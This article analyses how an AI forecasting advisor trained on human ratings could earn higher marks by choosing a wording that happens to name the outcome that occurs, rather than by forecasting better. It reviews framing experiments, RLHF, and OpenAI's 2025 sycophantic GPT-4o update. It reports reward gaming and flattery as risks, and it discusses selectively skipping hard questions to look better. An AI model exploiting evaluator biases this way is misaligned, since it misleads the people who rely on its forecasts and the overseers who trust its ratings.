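# How AI advisors can gain from wording when human evaluators are biased

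## The advisor, the evaluator and the wording of a forecast

A probability forecast gives a probability for each possible outcome of an event. Meteorologists have issued such forecasts for decades, and people now also get them from AI systems, on subjects from elections to football. Often an ordinary user or a paid rater judges the AI's forecasts by comparing what the system said with what happened and giving it a mark. Developers use such marks to train AI systems and to choose between versions, so people's marking habits can shape how the systems talk.

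Before a match between teams A and B that cannot end in a draw, an AI advisor could say "there is a 70% chance A wins" or "there is a 30% chance A loses". The two statements are equivalent. But if A loses and a human evaluator then rates the advisor's accuracy, the first wording may seem to have predicted the wrong winner, while the second seems at least to have anticipated the loss. In experiments, people have rated the second wording as more accurate. If evaluators do the same, can an advisor whose reward depends on their ratings gain from wording alone, without knowing any more about football?

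### Content, frame and two kinds of accuracy

The content of a forecast is the probability it gives to each outcome, which here is 70% for a win by A and 30% for a loss. A frame is one of several wordings with the same content. A frame is congruent if it names the outcome that occurred, whatever probability it gave that outcome. After A's defeat, "30% chance A loses" is congruent and "70% chance A wins" is not. If A had won, the reverse would be true. The advisor has to choose its wording before the match is over, when nobody can tell which frame will be congruent.

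Measured accuracy is a score that anyone can compute from the stated probability and the result. The usual choice is the Brier score, which for an event with two outcomes is

(p − x)²

where p is the probability given to the named outcome, and x is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is the best possible score and 1 the worst. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. Rewording the forecast replaces p with 1 − p and x with 1 − x, which flips the sign of the difference and leaves its square alone. All four of the obvious ways to put the forecast for the match therefore score the same.

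| Wording before the match | Frame, once A has lost | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| "70% chance A wins" | incongruent | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| "70% chance B loses" | incongruent | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| "30% chance A loses" | congruent | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| "30% chance B wins" | congruent | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |

The score comes from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), a short paper from the US Weather Bureau. Brier added up the squares for every outcome, so the forecast for A and B would get 0.98 on the original scale, where the worst possible score is 2. Brier worried about forecasters "playing the system", because it is often easier to predict how a forecast will affect the score than to predict the weather. Human ratings are also a verification system, so the same worry applies to them.

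One match is little evidence about an advisor. Over many forecasts one can also check calibration, which Dawid (1982) explains with rain in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*: when a forecaster gives events a probability of 30%, about 30% of them should happen in the long run. If an advisor gives some team a 70% chance of winning in each of 200 matches, about 140 of those teams should win. If the advisor instead words each forecast as a "30% chance of losing", about 60 of the teams should lose, which is the same requirement. Calibration alone is a modest achievement, because, as Dawid points out, a forecaster who quoted the long-run frequency of rain every day would have it. Brier gives an example of ten actual forecasts, where it rained on three of the ten occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on the original scale. A flat 30% would have matched the frequency of rain perfectly but scored a worse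 0.42.

Perceived accuracy is the evaluator's own rating of how accurate the advisor was, say on a scale from 1 to 9. It can differ from the computed score, and the difference matters most when an evaluator compares advisors. Suppose one advisor forecasts a "30% chance A loses", another forecasts a "65% chance A wins", and A loses. The second advisor was more accurate because it gave A's defeat a probability of 35%. Its Brier score is about 0.42, compared with 0.49 for the first, and lower is better. An evaluator who favors the advisor who named the actual result may still prefer the first, and will then rely on the worse forecaster for the next match.

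### When the content has really stayed the same

Two statements have the same content, and differ only in frame, if they give every possible outcome the same probability. If a draw is possible, "70% chance A wins" leaves 30% for a loss and a draw together, so "30% chance A loses" is a different forecast. Some listeners may also hear "70%" as "at least 70%". For them, the two wordings differ in content, because "at least a 30% chance A loses" means that A's chance of winning is at most 70%. Replacing the number with a word such as "likely" also changes the content, since the word covers a range of probabilities.

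Leaving out a caveat usually changes the content of a forecast. Suppose the advisor thinks team A has a 70% chance of winning if its goalkeeper is fit and a 40% chance otherwise, and that the goalkeeper has an 80% chance of being fit. A's overall chance of winning is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64%. If the advisor drops the condition and says "70% chance A wins", it raises its forecast by six points. A caveat about the advisor's evidence, such as "I have only seen last season's results", is harder to classify, because dropping it doesn't change the probabilities. But it does remove information the evaluator could use to decide how far to rely on them, so it makes more sense to treat the omission as a change of content than a change of style.

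Choosing which questions to answer is even further from wording. Suppose half the matches in a season have a 95% favorite and half have a 60% favorite, and an advisor is perfectly calibrated on both. Its expected Brier score is 0.0475 on the lopsided matches and 0.24 on the close ones, or about 0.14 overall. If it declines to forecast the close matches, its average falls to 0.0475 and it stays calibrated, although its forecasting has not improved. Dawid explicitly allows for forecasters who select the event they will forecast. Selecting questions this way improves both the computed score and the evaluator's impression, whereas changing the frame can improve only the impression. An auditor testing whether wording helps an advisor therefore has to hold the set of questions fixed.

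A deeper difficulty is that two statements can match in every probability and still tell a listener different things. Sher and McKenzie, in *Framing Effects*, begin with the classical principle of description invariance, which holds that equivalent descriptions should lead to the same decision. The standard example is beef labelled "75% lean" or "25% fat". They then distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Speakers tend to mention whatever stands out to them, so they are more likely to cite the success rate of an impressive research team than that of a poor team with an identical record. A listener who draws a conclusion from the choice of words may therefore be reasoning well. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, discuss the sentence "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which literally states that the two groups are equal but grammatically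 makes boys the standard of comparison. Philosophers dispute whether such extra information is part of what a sentence means or of what a speaker conveys by using it, and Fisher (2020), in *Meaning and framing*, examines this question using pairs like lean and fat beef.

Applied to forecasts, the objection is that wording can carry information beyond the stated probability. "30% chance A loses" might hint that the advisor had A's defeat in mind. If an advisor tended to mention defeat only when defeat was likelier than its number implied, an evaluator could fairly give credit for the wording. One can check whether a particular advisor does this by comparing results across wordings at the same stated probability. The defense also weakens once ratings drive the choice of words, because if an advisor says "loses" only because the word gets better ratings, that choice gives listeners no information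 about the match. Content here therefore means the stated probabilities, and any claim that the framing adds information needs its own evidence.

### What a careful evaluator would conclude

Calling an evaluator biased requires some standard of how a person ought to respond, and Bayes' rule supplies it. The rule turns a prior, a belief held before some evidence, into a posterior, the belief after it:

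P(state | evidence) = P(evidence | state) × P(state) / P(evidence)

Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds that the advisor is skilled rather than weak. A skilled advisor gives the actual result a probability as low as 30% in 20% of matches, and a weak advisor does so in 40%. If the advisor gave A a 70% chance of winning and A loses, the evaluator's belief that the advisor is skilled should fall to (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), or one third. The wording of the forecast doesn't affect this calculation unless skilled and weak advisors word their forecasts differently. An evaluator who ends up at one half after hearing "30% chance A loses" but at one quarter after "70% chance A wins" has made a mistake that an advisor can exploit through wording.

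Economists study this kind of influence with models of a sender, who controls what information is available, and a receiver, who updates a belief and then acts. In the standard example, from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Both start with a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor designs an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. When it points to guilt, Bayes' rule gives the judge a posterior of 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.5, just enough to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though the judge knows that only 30% are guilty.

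The advisor is the sender in this scheme and the evaluator the receiver, whose action is a rating or a decision to rely on the advice. The scheme fits only loosely, because the prosecutor gains by choosing what evidence to produce and cannot distort or conceal the result, while an advisor that changes only its frame produces no new evidence. A receiver who follows Bayes' rule and knows that the choice of frame carries no information will respond to both wordings alike, so such an advisor can gain only from the receiver's errors.

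### How ratings become training reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way of turning people's opinions of an AI's answers into a training signal. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic method. Developers start with a language model that can already follow instructions, show people two or more of its answers to the same prompt, and record which one each person prefers. They then use these choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. In the usual version, a one-point lead corresponds to about a 73% chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually collect comparisons,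 but they can also use marks out of five or a thumbs-up button. Whatever sways the raters can affect the score, and Lambert warns that biases in preference data pass easily to the final model. RLHF is now only one part of the later stage of training. For tasks such as mathematics, developers can also reward answers that a program has checked.

An advisor can come to favor a wording through this process without representing the evaluator's mistake or having any aim regarding the evaluator. Suppose that early in training it arbitrarily says "A wins" in half of its forecasts and "A loses" in the other half, and that over many matches one wording earns an average reward of 6 and the other 5. The algorithm then makes the wording that earned 6 more frequent. Selecting among advisors has the same effect. If a company builds ten versions of an advisor and releases the one with the best ratings, it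 may be picking the one whose phrasing happens to appeal to the raters, even if all ten make identical forecasts.

Something similar has happened with a different bias. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The update had the unintended effect of making the model flatter users and endorse their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the clicks had likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The episode concerned agreement rather than the framing of forecasts, and it involved several changes at once,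 so it cannot show how strongly ratings would affect wording.

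## Evidence that naming the actual outcome makes a forecast seem more accurate

An advisor can learn from ratings which wording to use only if evaluators rate equivalent forecasts differently. The psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen presented an early sign that they do in a 1987 talk. Teigen had invented two economists, one who thought it "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 in October and one who thought it "not quite certain". Teigen (2025) recalls in *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* that two thirds of one group said the "not quite certain" economist had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told a different group that the price had reached $20 and asked which economist had been more right. Two thirds chose the "possible" economist, even though most of the first group had thought that economist had the lower probability in mind.

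Words such as "possible" cover a range of probabilities, so nobody can say exactly how far apart the two economists were. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* (Yeung, 2014) avoided this problem by using percentages in seven experiments, six with online workers in the United States and one at a university in Beijing. Yeung invented the stories so that nobody would have a reason to prefer either result.

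### Ratings of equivalent forecasts

In Experiment 1A, 112 people imagined chatting with another student before a college football game. Half read that the student gave University B a 30% chance of winning, and half read that the student gave University A a 70% chance. Everyone then learned that B had won. Both forecasts have a Brier score of 0.49, but 29 of the 56 people who read the "70%" version called the forecast wrong (51.8%), compared with 12 of the 56 who read the "30%" version (21.4%). On a scale from 1 to 9, people rated the accuracy of the "30%" forecast 4.91 on average and that of the "70%" forecast 3.34. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of that size would mean that a random person in the "30%" group gave a higher rating than a random person in the "70%" group about three times in four.

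Yeung also varied how people learned the result. Whether they read that A lost to B or that B defeated A made no detectable difference to their ratings (4.25 and 4.00). Ratings were also no higher when the forecast and the announcement mentioned the same team (4.05) than when they did not (4.20). So people gave higher marks when the forecast named the event that happened, not simply when a team's name was repeated. People who knew a lot about football were not clearly less affected, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 112.

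The Beijing replication, Experiment 1B, used a Chinese translation, replaced football with basketball, and found almost the same gap in ratings. Its sample is the weakest in the series, however. Of 137 participants, 62 failed a test of whether they had read the instructions, which left 75. Participants took that test before they saw the forecast, so the forecast's wording cannot have caused anyone to fail, but the result describes only people who read carefully. Asking whether a forecast was "wrong" might have put people in a fault-finding mood before they gave their rating, so in Experiment 2 Yeung asked another group whether it was "right". In the congruent condition, 55.0% said yes, compared with 21.1% in the incongruent condition, and the ratings again differed by more than a point and a half.

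| Experiment | People | Congruent rating (1–9) | Incongruent rating (1–9) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, US election | 82 | 4.58 | 3.17 | 1.41 |
| 1A, football | 112 | 4.91 | 3.34 | 1.57 |
| 1B, basketball, Beijing | 75 | 5.55 | 4.00 | 1.55 |
| 2, football, "right?" | 78 | 5.05 | 3.39 | 1.66 |
| 3, European election | 133 | 4.32 | 2.42 | 1.90 |

*Framing effects in evaluation of accuracy of others' predictions* (Yeung, 2013), an earlier conference paper, reports the pilot. A few weeks after Barack Obama beat Mitt Romney in 2012, Yeung asked people to suppose that Romney had won. A polling company's forecast had given either Romney a 20% chance or Obama an 80% chance, and people rated how accurate and how useful it was. Usefulness is closer to whether they would rely on the forecaster again, but the evidence for an effect on it is weaker. The usefulness rating was 4.30 when the forecast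 named Romney and 3.45 when it named Obama, a difference that chance could plausibly produce (p = 0.09).

Experiment 3 tested four wordings of the same election forecast. A polling company had forecast a race between two parties, the CTS and the NRT, and the CTS won. Each group read that the company had given the CTS a 20% chance of winning, the CTS an 80% chance of losing, the NRT an 80% chance of winning, or the NRT a 20% chance of losing. The Brier score is 0.64 in every case. The two congruent wordings, which named what actually happened (the CTS winning or the NRT losing), had an average rating of 4.32, compared with 2.42 for the two incongruent ones. But the gap was smallest between the two forecasts that used the word "winning", which are probably the ones a real pollster would choose between. "CTS 20%" was rated 3.72 and "NRT 80%" 2.72, and with only 64 people in those two groups,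 the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.067). The less natural "losing" versions therefore account for part of the larger average gap, although Yeung found no reliable evidence that the effect was stronger for them.

The form of the question also seems to matter. Graded ratings differed significantly in every row of the table. When Yeung asked people to judge forecasts as simply right or wrong, the congruent forecast did better all four times, but the difference was not statistically significant in the pilot or in Beijing. Ratings out of nine may therefore show the effect more reliably than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though the experiments were not designed to compare the two.

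### Picking the worse of two forecasters

Yeung's Experiment 5 asked participants to choose between two forecasters, much like the comparisons used to train a reward model. The congruent forecast, which named the actual outcome, was slightly less accurate than its rival. Participants played an analyst at an investment firm reviewing two subordinates. One had said there was an 80% chance that a technology company would go public, and the other had said there was a 15% chance that it would not. The company stayed private. The first subordinate's forecast implied a 20% probability of that result, so the Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.64 for the "80%" forecast and about 0.72 for the "15%" forecast. Each subordinate had also made two other predictions, one of which came true.

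Of the 85 people whose answers Yeung analyzed, 56 (65.9%) said that the subordinate with the congruent but worse forecast had made the better predictions. They averaged 4.43 correct answers on an eight-question test of number skills, against 5.41 for those who picked the better forecaster. This is a correlation, so teaching people arithmetic might not change their choices, but it suggests that a company's choice of raters could affect how much an advisor gains from wording.

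The order of presentation mattered about as much as the wording. Of the 85 people, 56 chose the congruent forecaster and 55 chose whichever forecaster they had read about first. When the congruent forecaster came first, 35 of 44 people chose that forecaster, compared with 21 of 41 when the other came first. The overall figure of 65.9% therefore averages a strong preference and a nearly even split. The handicap was only five percentage points, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy an advisor could lose and still be preferred for its wording.

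### Showing people both wordings

People may not notice that the two forecasts are equivalent. In Experiment 6, 115 people read that a friend, Chris, had predicted either a 20% chance that the NRT party would win an election or an 80% chance that the CTS party would, and they knew that one of the two had to win. The NRT won. On a scale from 1 to 7, people gave the forecast an average of 3.29 when it had named the NRT (the congruent version) and 2.07 when it had named the CTS (the incongruent version). Yeung then showed everyone the other wording, explained that it could also express Chris's prediction, and asked whether the two were logically the same. Of the 115 people, 85 (73.9%) agreed or strongly agreed that they were. Everyone then rated the original version again and was allowed to change their rating.

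The reminder shrank the gap from 1.22 to 0.70, a drop of about 43%, but the remaining gap was still statistically significant. The congruent version fell to 3.00 and the incongruent one rose to 2.30. This result bears on the policy of always showing both wordings, which a later section discusses.

The design does not quite show that people who fully understand the equivalence still prefer the congruent forecast. Each person rated the same version twice, about a minute apart, and 58.3% gave the same number both times. Some may have done so because they stood by their first rating, and others because changing an answer feels like admitting a mistake. The gap might have been smaller if Yeung had shown both wordings to a new group before any rating. Participants also thought the wording affected them less than it would affect a friend (2.55 against 3.30 on a scale of influence), so an evaluator's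 assurance that the phrasing made no difference is weak evidence.

### Why a matching outcome might count for so much

Yeung took the prediction from fuzzy-trace theory, which Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd developed to explain other framing effects. According to the theory, people take in both the exact details of a statement and its gist, and prefer to reason with the crudest gist that is enough for the task. The gist of "B has a 30% chance of winning" is that B might win, while the gist of "A has a 70% chance of winning" is that A might win. Once B has won, only the first gist matches the outcome, and people overlook the percentages, which would have shown that the two forecasts are equivalent.

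Another explanation is based on people's tendency to give more weight to information they can compare directly with what they are judging. An evaluator can easily compare "B will win" with "B won", but it is much harder to compare "30%" with a single game that B either won or lost. On this account, an evaluator may remember the number but not know how to judge it against the result.

Yeung never tested whether people remembered the percentages, so the experiments cannot show whether people forgot the numbers or had trouble using them. Part of the gap remained in Experiment 6, where people had just reread both percentages, and this fits trouble using the numbers at least as well as forgetting them. The results do count against some other explanations. If people had considered only which side the forecaster favored, they would have marked both wordings down equally, since both favor the loser.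 The effect also does not seem to be a punishment for overconfidence. In Experiment 5, people's views on which analyst was more confident had no detectable connection with which one they thought had predicted better, even though "80%" may sound bolder than "15%". Experiment 4 also found the effect where the congruent wording had the higher number.

In a later experiment, reported in a conference poster with the same title as the 2014 paper, Yeung (2015) varied the stated chance that the NRT party would win or lose from 2% to 98%. Because the party won, ratings should rise with the stated chance of winning and fall steadily with the stated chance of losing. Ratings of the "losing" forecasts did not fall steadily. Yeung read this as initial evidence that people mishandle the number mainly when the forecast names the outcome that did not occur.

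### Probability words and credibility

No independent team appears to have directly repeated Yeung's percentage experiments. The closest support comes from research on verbal forecasts, where phrases can suggest similar probabilities but draw attention to different outcomes. For example, "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, while "a small chance" draws attention to it happening. This research often measures credibility, which includes trust in the forecaster and is therefore closer to an evaluator's decision to rely on that forecaster.

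Scientists who issue warnings will sometimes call an event "unlikely" and then see it happen. In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark point out that, on a common reading of the word, this should happen about one time in five. Their experiments showed that when such an event did happen, a forecaster who had called it "unlikely" lost more credibility than one who had given a number such as 20%. People may trust numbers more than words, or "unlikely" may draw attention to the event not happening, while "a 20% chance" draws attention to it happening. The experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations because they covered only cases where the unlikely event happened, and both explanations predict the same result in those cases.

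Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, separated the explanations by adding forecasts that turned out well. Participants imagined asking a financial advisor about a stock. The advisor said that a substantial rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance". In the scenario, participants followed the advice, buying after a high forecast and staying out after a low one, and ended up richer or poorer. If people simply prefer numbers, they should always rate the numerical advisor higher. If the direction of the wording matters, "unlikely" should lower the advisor's ratings when the stock rises and raise them when it falls.

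Advisors seemed more credible when their wording pointed toward the actual outcome. In the first experiment, with 258 people, the advisor who said "20%" had more credibility after a rise than the one who said "unlikely", by almost a full standard deviation. After a fall, the advisor who said "unlikely" had more credibility, by 0.8 of a standard deviation. For the high forecasts, where both "likely" and "70%" point toward a rise, the format made no detectable difference. A second experiment, with 601 people and slightly different percentages, produced the same pattern with somewhat smaller gaps.

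Replacing a number with a word changes the content, so this is not strictly a test of framing. The second group of participants took "unlikely" to mean about 48% on average, far above the 25% that the researchers had paired with it. Given that difference, the advisor who said "unlikely" should have looked better after a rise than the one who said 25%, but instead looked worse.

Collins and Mandel also concluded that evaluators ignore degrees of accuracy, but the data support this conclusion less well. They combined each person's view of how clearly the advisor had recommended a course of action with whether that course had paid off. Once they accounted for this measure, the computed error of the forecast had almost no remaining correlation with credibility. In the numerical conditions, though, the error could take only two values: 0.25 if the advice paid off and 0.75 if it did not. It therefore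 showed only whether the advice had worked, which the combined measure already included, so the analysis cannot show whether evaluators notice finer differences in accuracy.

Two researchers from the earlier team then compared verbal phrases with each other. In *Maintaining credibility when communicating uncertainty*, Jenkins and Harris (2018) gave 436 people expert forecasts, for example of how far a flood would spread. The forecasts used either "doubtful" or "a small chance" for low probabilities, and either "not entirely definite" or "a good chance" for high ones. The less probable result always occurred. People judged a forecast less correct when its phrase had pointed away from that result. The forecaster also lost more credibility, but only with the high-probability phrases. The phrases in each pair were closely but not perfectly matched. In pilot studies, people had translated "doubtful"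 as 25%, "a small chance" as 30.5%, "not entirely definite" as 70% and "a good chance" as 80%. The phrase that pointed toward the actual result therefore gave it a slightly higher probability, by about five points in the first pair and ten in the second, and deserved a slightly better rating. In a later article with the same main title, Jenkins and Harris (2020) reported that phrases pointing away from the result also reduced credibility and perceived correctness when the more probable result occurred.

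Numerical forecasts also direct attention to particular outcomes, which helps connect this work with Yeung's. *Combining verbal forecasts*, by Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, reports a study of 597 people's responses to statements such as "it is 30–40% likely" that a stock would close higher in a year. Most people thought even this low number drew attention to a possible rise. When a second analyst repeated the same low forecast, people raised their own estimate of the chance of a rise. The word "likely" may have contributed to that, as "chance" may have in Yeung's forecasts. Either way, a forecaster who says "30% chance B wins" seems to get people thinking about B winning, and looks prescient if B does win.

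### "80%" or "at least 80%"

One objection to calling these ratings mistaken is that people may hear the percentages as minimums. People often hear numbers this way in ordinary speech, where somebody with $25 can truthfully say "I have $20". Mandel found in 2014 that this matters in a famous framing problem about a disease that threatens 600 lives. Readers who take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200 do not treat it as equivalent to "400 people will die", and have good reason to prefer it.

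The "at least" reading would justify the whole effect in Yeung's election. "At least a 20% chance that the NRT wins" gives the NRT, which won, a probability between 20% and 100%, so the forecast's Brier score is between 0.64 and a perfect 0. "At least an 80% chance that the CTS wins" gives the NRT 20% or less, so the score is between 0.64 and 1. The congruent forecast is therefore at least as accurate as the other, and a sensible evaluator would rate it higher.

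Experiment 6 offers some evidence against the idea that people hear both numbers as minimums. Anyone who did should deny that the two statements are equivalent, yet most people agreed that they were. Yeung also read the explanations of the 16 people who disagreed or were neutral, and none mentioned a minimum or a maximum. Five brought up minor parties, which the story had excluded, three actually explained why the statements were the same, three appealed to intuition, and five were unclear.

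This makes the "at least" reading an unlikely explanation for most of the effect, but does not rule it out. People seldom describe how they interpret a number unless asked. Yeung had also just told participants that the second wording was another way to state the same prediction, which invites agreement and may have corrected an "at least" reading they had during the first rating. If so, some of the drop from 1.22 to 0.70 could reflect participants revising what they thought Chris had said. An experiment in which the forecaster said "exactly 80%" would settle the matter.

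### What a choice of words can reveal

The more serious objection is that the two wordings convey different information, even though the numbers are exact. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, treat two wordings as equivalent in information only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker chose.

In 2003, McKenzie and Nelson linked such inferences to reference points. Calling a glass "half empty" invites comparison with a full one, and calling it "half full" invites comparison with an empty one. Holmes and colleagues describe a similar inference from the beef labels, where "75% lean" suggests that beef is usually less lean than that. Teigen and colleagues cite evidence of the same habit in forecasting, from an experiment in which people had to describe a 30% chance of rain. They more often called rain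 "unlikely" if the chance had fallen from 50%, and preferred a positive phrase such as "a small chance" if it had risen from 10%. A listener who hears "a small chance of rain" can therefore reasonably suspect that the chance has risen.

In the football story, "University B has a 30% chance of winning" could likewise suggest that B was doing better than people had expected. When B wins, it is not absurd to give the student a little credit for drawing attention to B. In Experiment 5, the wording would need to add only a little information, since the two forecasts were five points apart. But it would still have to persuade the evaluator that an analyst who said 15% believed the chance was above 20%, which is a lot to infer from wording.

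Experiment 6 does not answer this objection. Yeung asked whether the two statements were logically the same, and a person can agree that they are while still thinking that Chris revealed something by choosing one of them. People saw both wordings, but Chris had used only one. Yeung acknowledges the distinction but maintains that inconsistent ratings are still a problem for evaluating predictions. That is right if the ratings are meant to measure the accuracy of the stated probabilities. It does not show that the raters were unreasonable, and Yeung never asked them what they had inferred. A further experiment could tell participants that a coin toss had determined the wording. If the gap then disappeared, they had probably been reading something into the forecaster's choice.

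The defense weakens once an advisor chooses its words to get higher ratings. Leong (2018) found that speakers chose informative frames in a condition that called for cooperation. Suppose helpful forecasters mention the underdog in 60% of games where its chances have been rising and in 20% of other games, and the two kinds of game are equally common. By Bayes' rule, a listener who hears the underdog mentioned should put the probability that its chances have been rising at 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 75%.

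Suppose training changes the advisor's habits, so that it mentions the underdog in 40% of games whatever the trend. The listener hears about underdogs as often as before, but the wording no longer carries any information about the trend, so the right answer is 50%. An evaluator who keeps answering 75% is using a rule that was sound for a speaker with different habits. The rule also fails for an advisor that always names the likelier winner, because that advisor's wording only repeats what the percentage already conveys. Evaluators could notice the change only by comparing the advisor's wording with the trends over many games, which a rater who sees one forecast and one result cannot do.

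### When the forecaster is an AI

Yeung's forecasters were all human (students, pollsters and financial analysts), and people might be more or less forgiving of an AI's wording. Two recent experiments compare how people judge forecasts from AI and from humans, but neither tests whether naming the actual outcome makes a forecast seem more accurate.

In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) recruited 900 people and analyzed the answers of 810. Each participant saw 24 records of eight outcomes, marked only as successes and failures, and decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same records, but some believed they showed stock predictions by a language model such as ChatGPT, some stock predictions by a human, and some rolls of dice. People counted on success more often after a mostly successful record than after the same record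 with successes and failures swapped, by 61 percentage points for human predictions, 56 for AI predictions and 30 for dice. The human and AI figures were not statistically distinguishable in a simple comparison, but a regression on the individual decisions found a somewhat stronger response to human records. Long runs of success or failure affected people's expectations about AI and human forecasters in much the same way.

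People judge an AI forecaster on its record nearly as strongly as they judge a person. Herold and colleagues decided which forecasts counted as successes, and their participants never read a forecast. With probability forecasts, evaluators have to decide this themselves, and Experiment 1A shows how far their verdict can depend on wording. If an evaluator counts "30% chance B wins" as a success and "70% chance A wins" as a failure after B wins, the error could affect whether they rely on the advisor next time. No experiment has yet tested both steps with the same people.

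Nakamura and Kimura (2026), in *How can AI probabilities be informative?*, did show people the forecasts, but not the results. They asked 222 university students to evaluate 23 expressions of probability, some verbal and some numerical, about a rise in stock prices. The source was either an AI or a human expert. In both cases students found extreme probabilities more informative than moderate ones. The researchers modeled this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a stated probability p lies from the probability q that the listener held before. For two outcomes its usual form is

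p × ln(p / q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

For a student who began at 50%, the distance to a forecast of 90% is about 0.37, and the distance to a forecast of 60% is only 0.02. In the fitted model, students gave this distance less weight when the forecast came from an AI, and also assumed a lower starting chance of a rise. This suggests that they respond more cautiously to AI forecasts before the result is known. The model cannot measure the effect of wording, because its formula gives the same value for "30% chance of a rise" as for "70% chance of no rise". Using Yeung's gap of about a point and a half to predict ratings of an AI advisor is therefore an assumption, though a reasonable starting point.

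## Which wording earns the best expected rating

Because an advisor usually words its forecast before anyone knows the result, it can only choose which outcome to name and take the rating that follows. If people rate it many times, what counts is the average:

expected rating = q × (rating if the named outcome happens) + (1 − q) × (rating if it does not)

Here q is the chance of the outcome that the wording names. For a calibrated advisor, q is 0.7 when it says "70% chance A wins" and 0.3 when it says "30% chance A loses". Comparing the two wordings takes four ratings, one for each wording after each result. Most of Yeung's experiments used a single result and so provide only two of these ratings, but Experiment 4 provides all four.

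### One forecast after both results

In Experiment 4, Yeung analyzed answers from 124 people who imagined talking to another student about a closely contested proposal on student bus passes. The student had said either that there was a 70% chance the proposal would pass or a 30% chance it would fail. Participants learned how the vote went and rated the forecast's accuracy from 1 to 7. They then supposed that the vote had gone the other way and rated the same forecast again. Some people rated a pass first and others a failure first, and the figures below average the two orders.

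| Wording | Rating if the proposal passes | Rating if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "70% chance it will pass" | 5.73 | 2.69 |
| "30% chance it will fail" | 3.90 | 3.90 |

Whether the proposal passed or failed, the wording that named the actual result got a higher rating. The forecast gave passing a 70% chance, so it was far more accurate if the proposal passed (a Brier score of 0.09) than if it failed (0.49). Yet in the second row, people who read "30% chance it will fail" gave it the same rating either way.

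One simple explanation is that a forecast is rated higher if it gave the actual result 70% rather than 30%, and also if it named that result. "70% chance it will pass" does both if the result is a pass and neither if it is a fail, so the 3.04-point difference between its ratings is the sum of the two effects. "30% chance it will fail" does only one of them in either case, and the effects cancel out. Each effect must then be worth about a point and a half, so naming the right event would raise the rating as much as giving it 40 more percentage points.

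Similarly, in Collins and Mandel's first stock market experiment, the outcome of the forecast made a large difference to the advisor's credibility in every condition except the one where the advisor had given a rise "about a 20% chance". They suggest that a low number is ambiguous in direction because it draws attention to a rise while indicating that a rise is improbable.

### Naming the likelier outcome

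If proposals with a 70% chance of passing do pass 70% of the time, the expected ratings are:

"70% chance it will pass": 0.7 × 5.73 + 0.3 × 2.69 = 4.82

"30% chance it will fail": 0.3 × 3.90 + 0.7 × 3.90 = 3.90

Naming the likelier outcome therefore raises the advisor's expected rating by 0.92 points on a seven-point scale, without changing what the advisor knows or its Brier score. Yeung reported no such advantage. The two wordings averaged 4.2 and 3.9 across all ratings, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.19), and Yeung concluded that the effect appears only with respect to a specific outcome. But every participant rated one pass and one failure, so this comparison weights the two results equally, as if proposals with a 70% chance passed only half the time. Equal weighting is right for testing whether people prefer one phrase in general. However, an advisor whose forecasts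 are calibrated will see more passes than failures, so passes will count for more in its average rating.

The expected ratings are a new calculation from Yeung's averages and depend on several assumptions. The experiment tested only one stated probability, the scenario was imaginary, and half the ratings were for an outcome that participants had just learned did not happen. Group averages also don't show how much individual evaluators differ. The 0.92 advantage includes an overall difference of 0.3 between the two phrases, which may be due to chance. Without that difference, the advantage is about 0.6, entirely because the likelier outcome happens more often.

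Any figure for other probabilities is a guess. If naming the right event were always worth 1.5 points, naming the favorite would gain 1.5 × (2q − 1) points, where q is the favorite's chance. The gain would be zero at 50%, 0.3 points at 60% and 1.2 points at 90%. Yeung's later experiment, with stated chances from 2% to 98%, could test this, but the poster shows its ratings only as a graph.

People often name the more likely outcome anyway. In Experiment 6, Yeung asked which sounded more natural, an 80% chance that one party would win or a 20% chance that the other would. The most common answer was "about the same", but the remaining answers leaned toward the 80% version. This preference depended partly on reading order. It was clear among people who had read the 80% version first and almost absent among those who had read the 20% version first.

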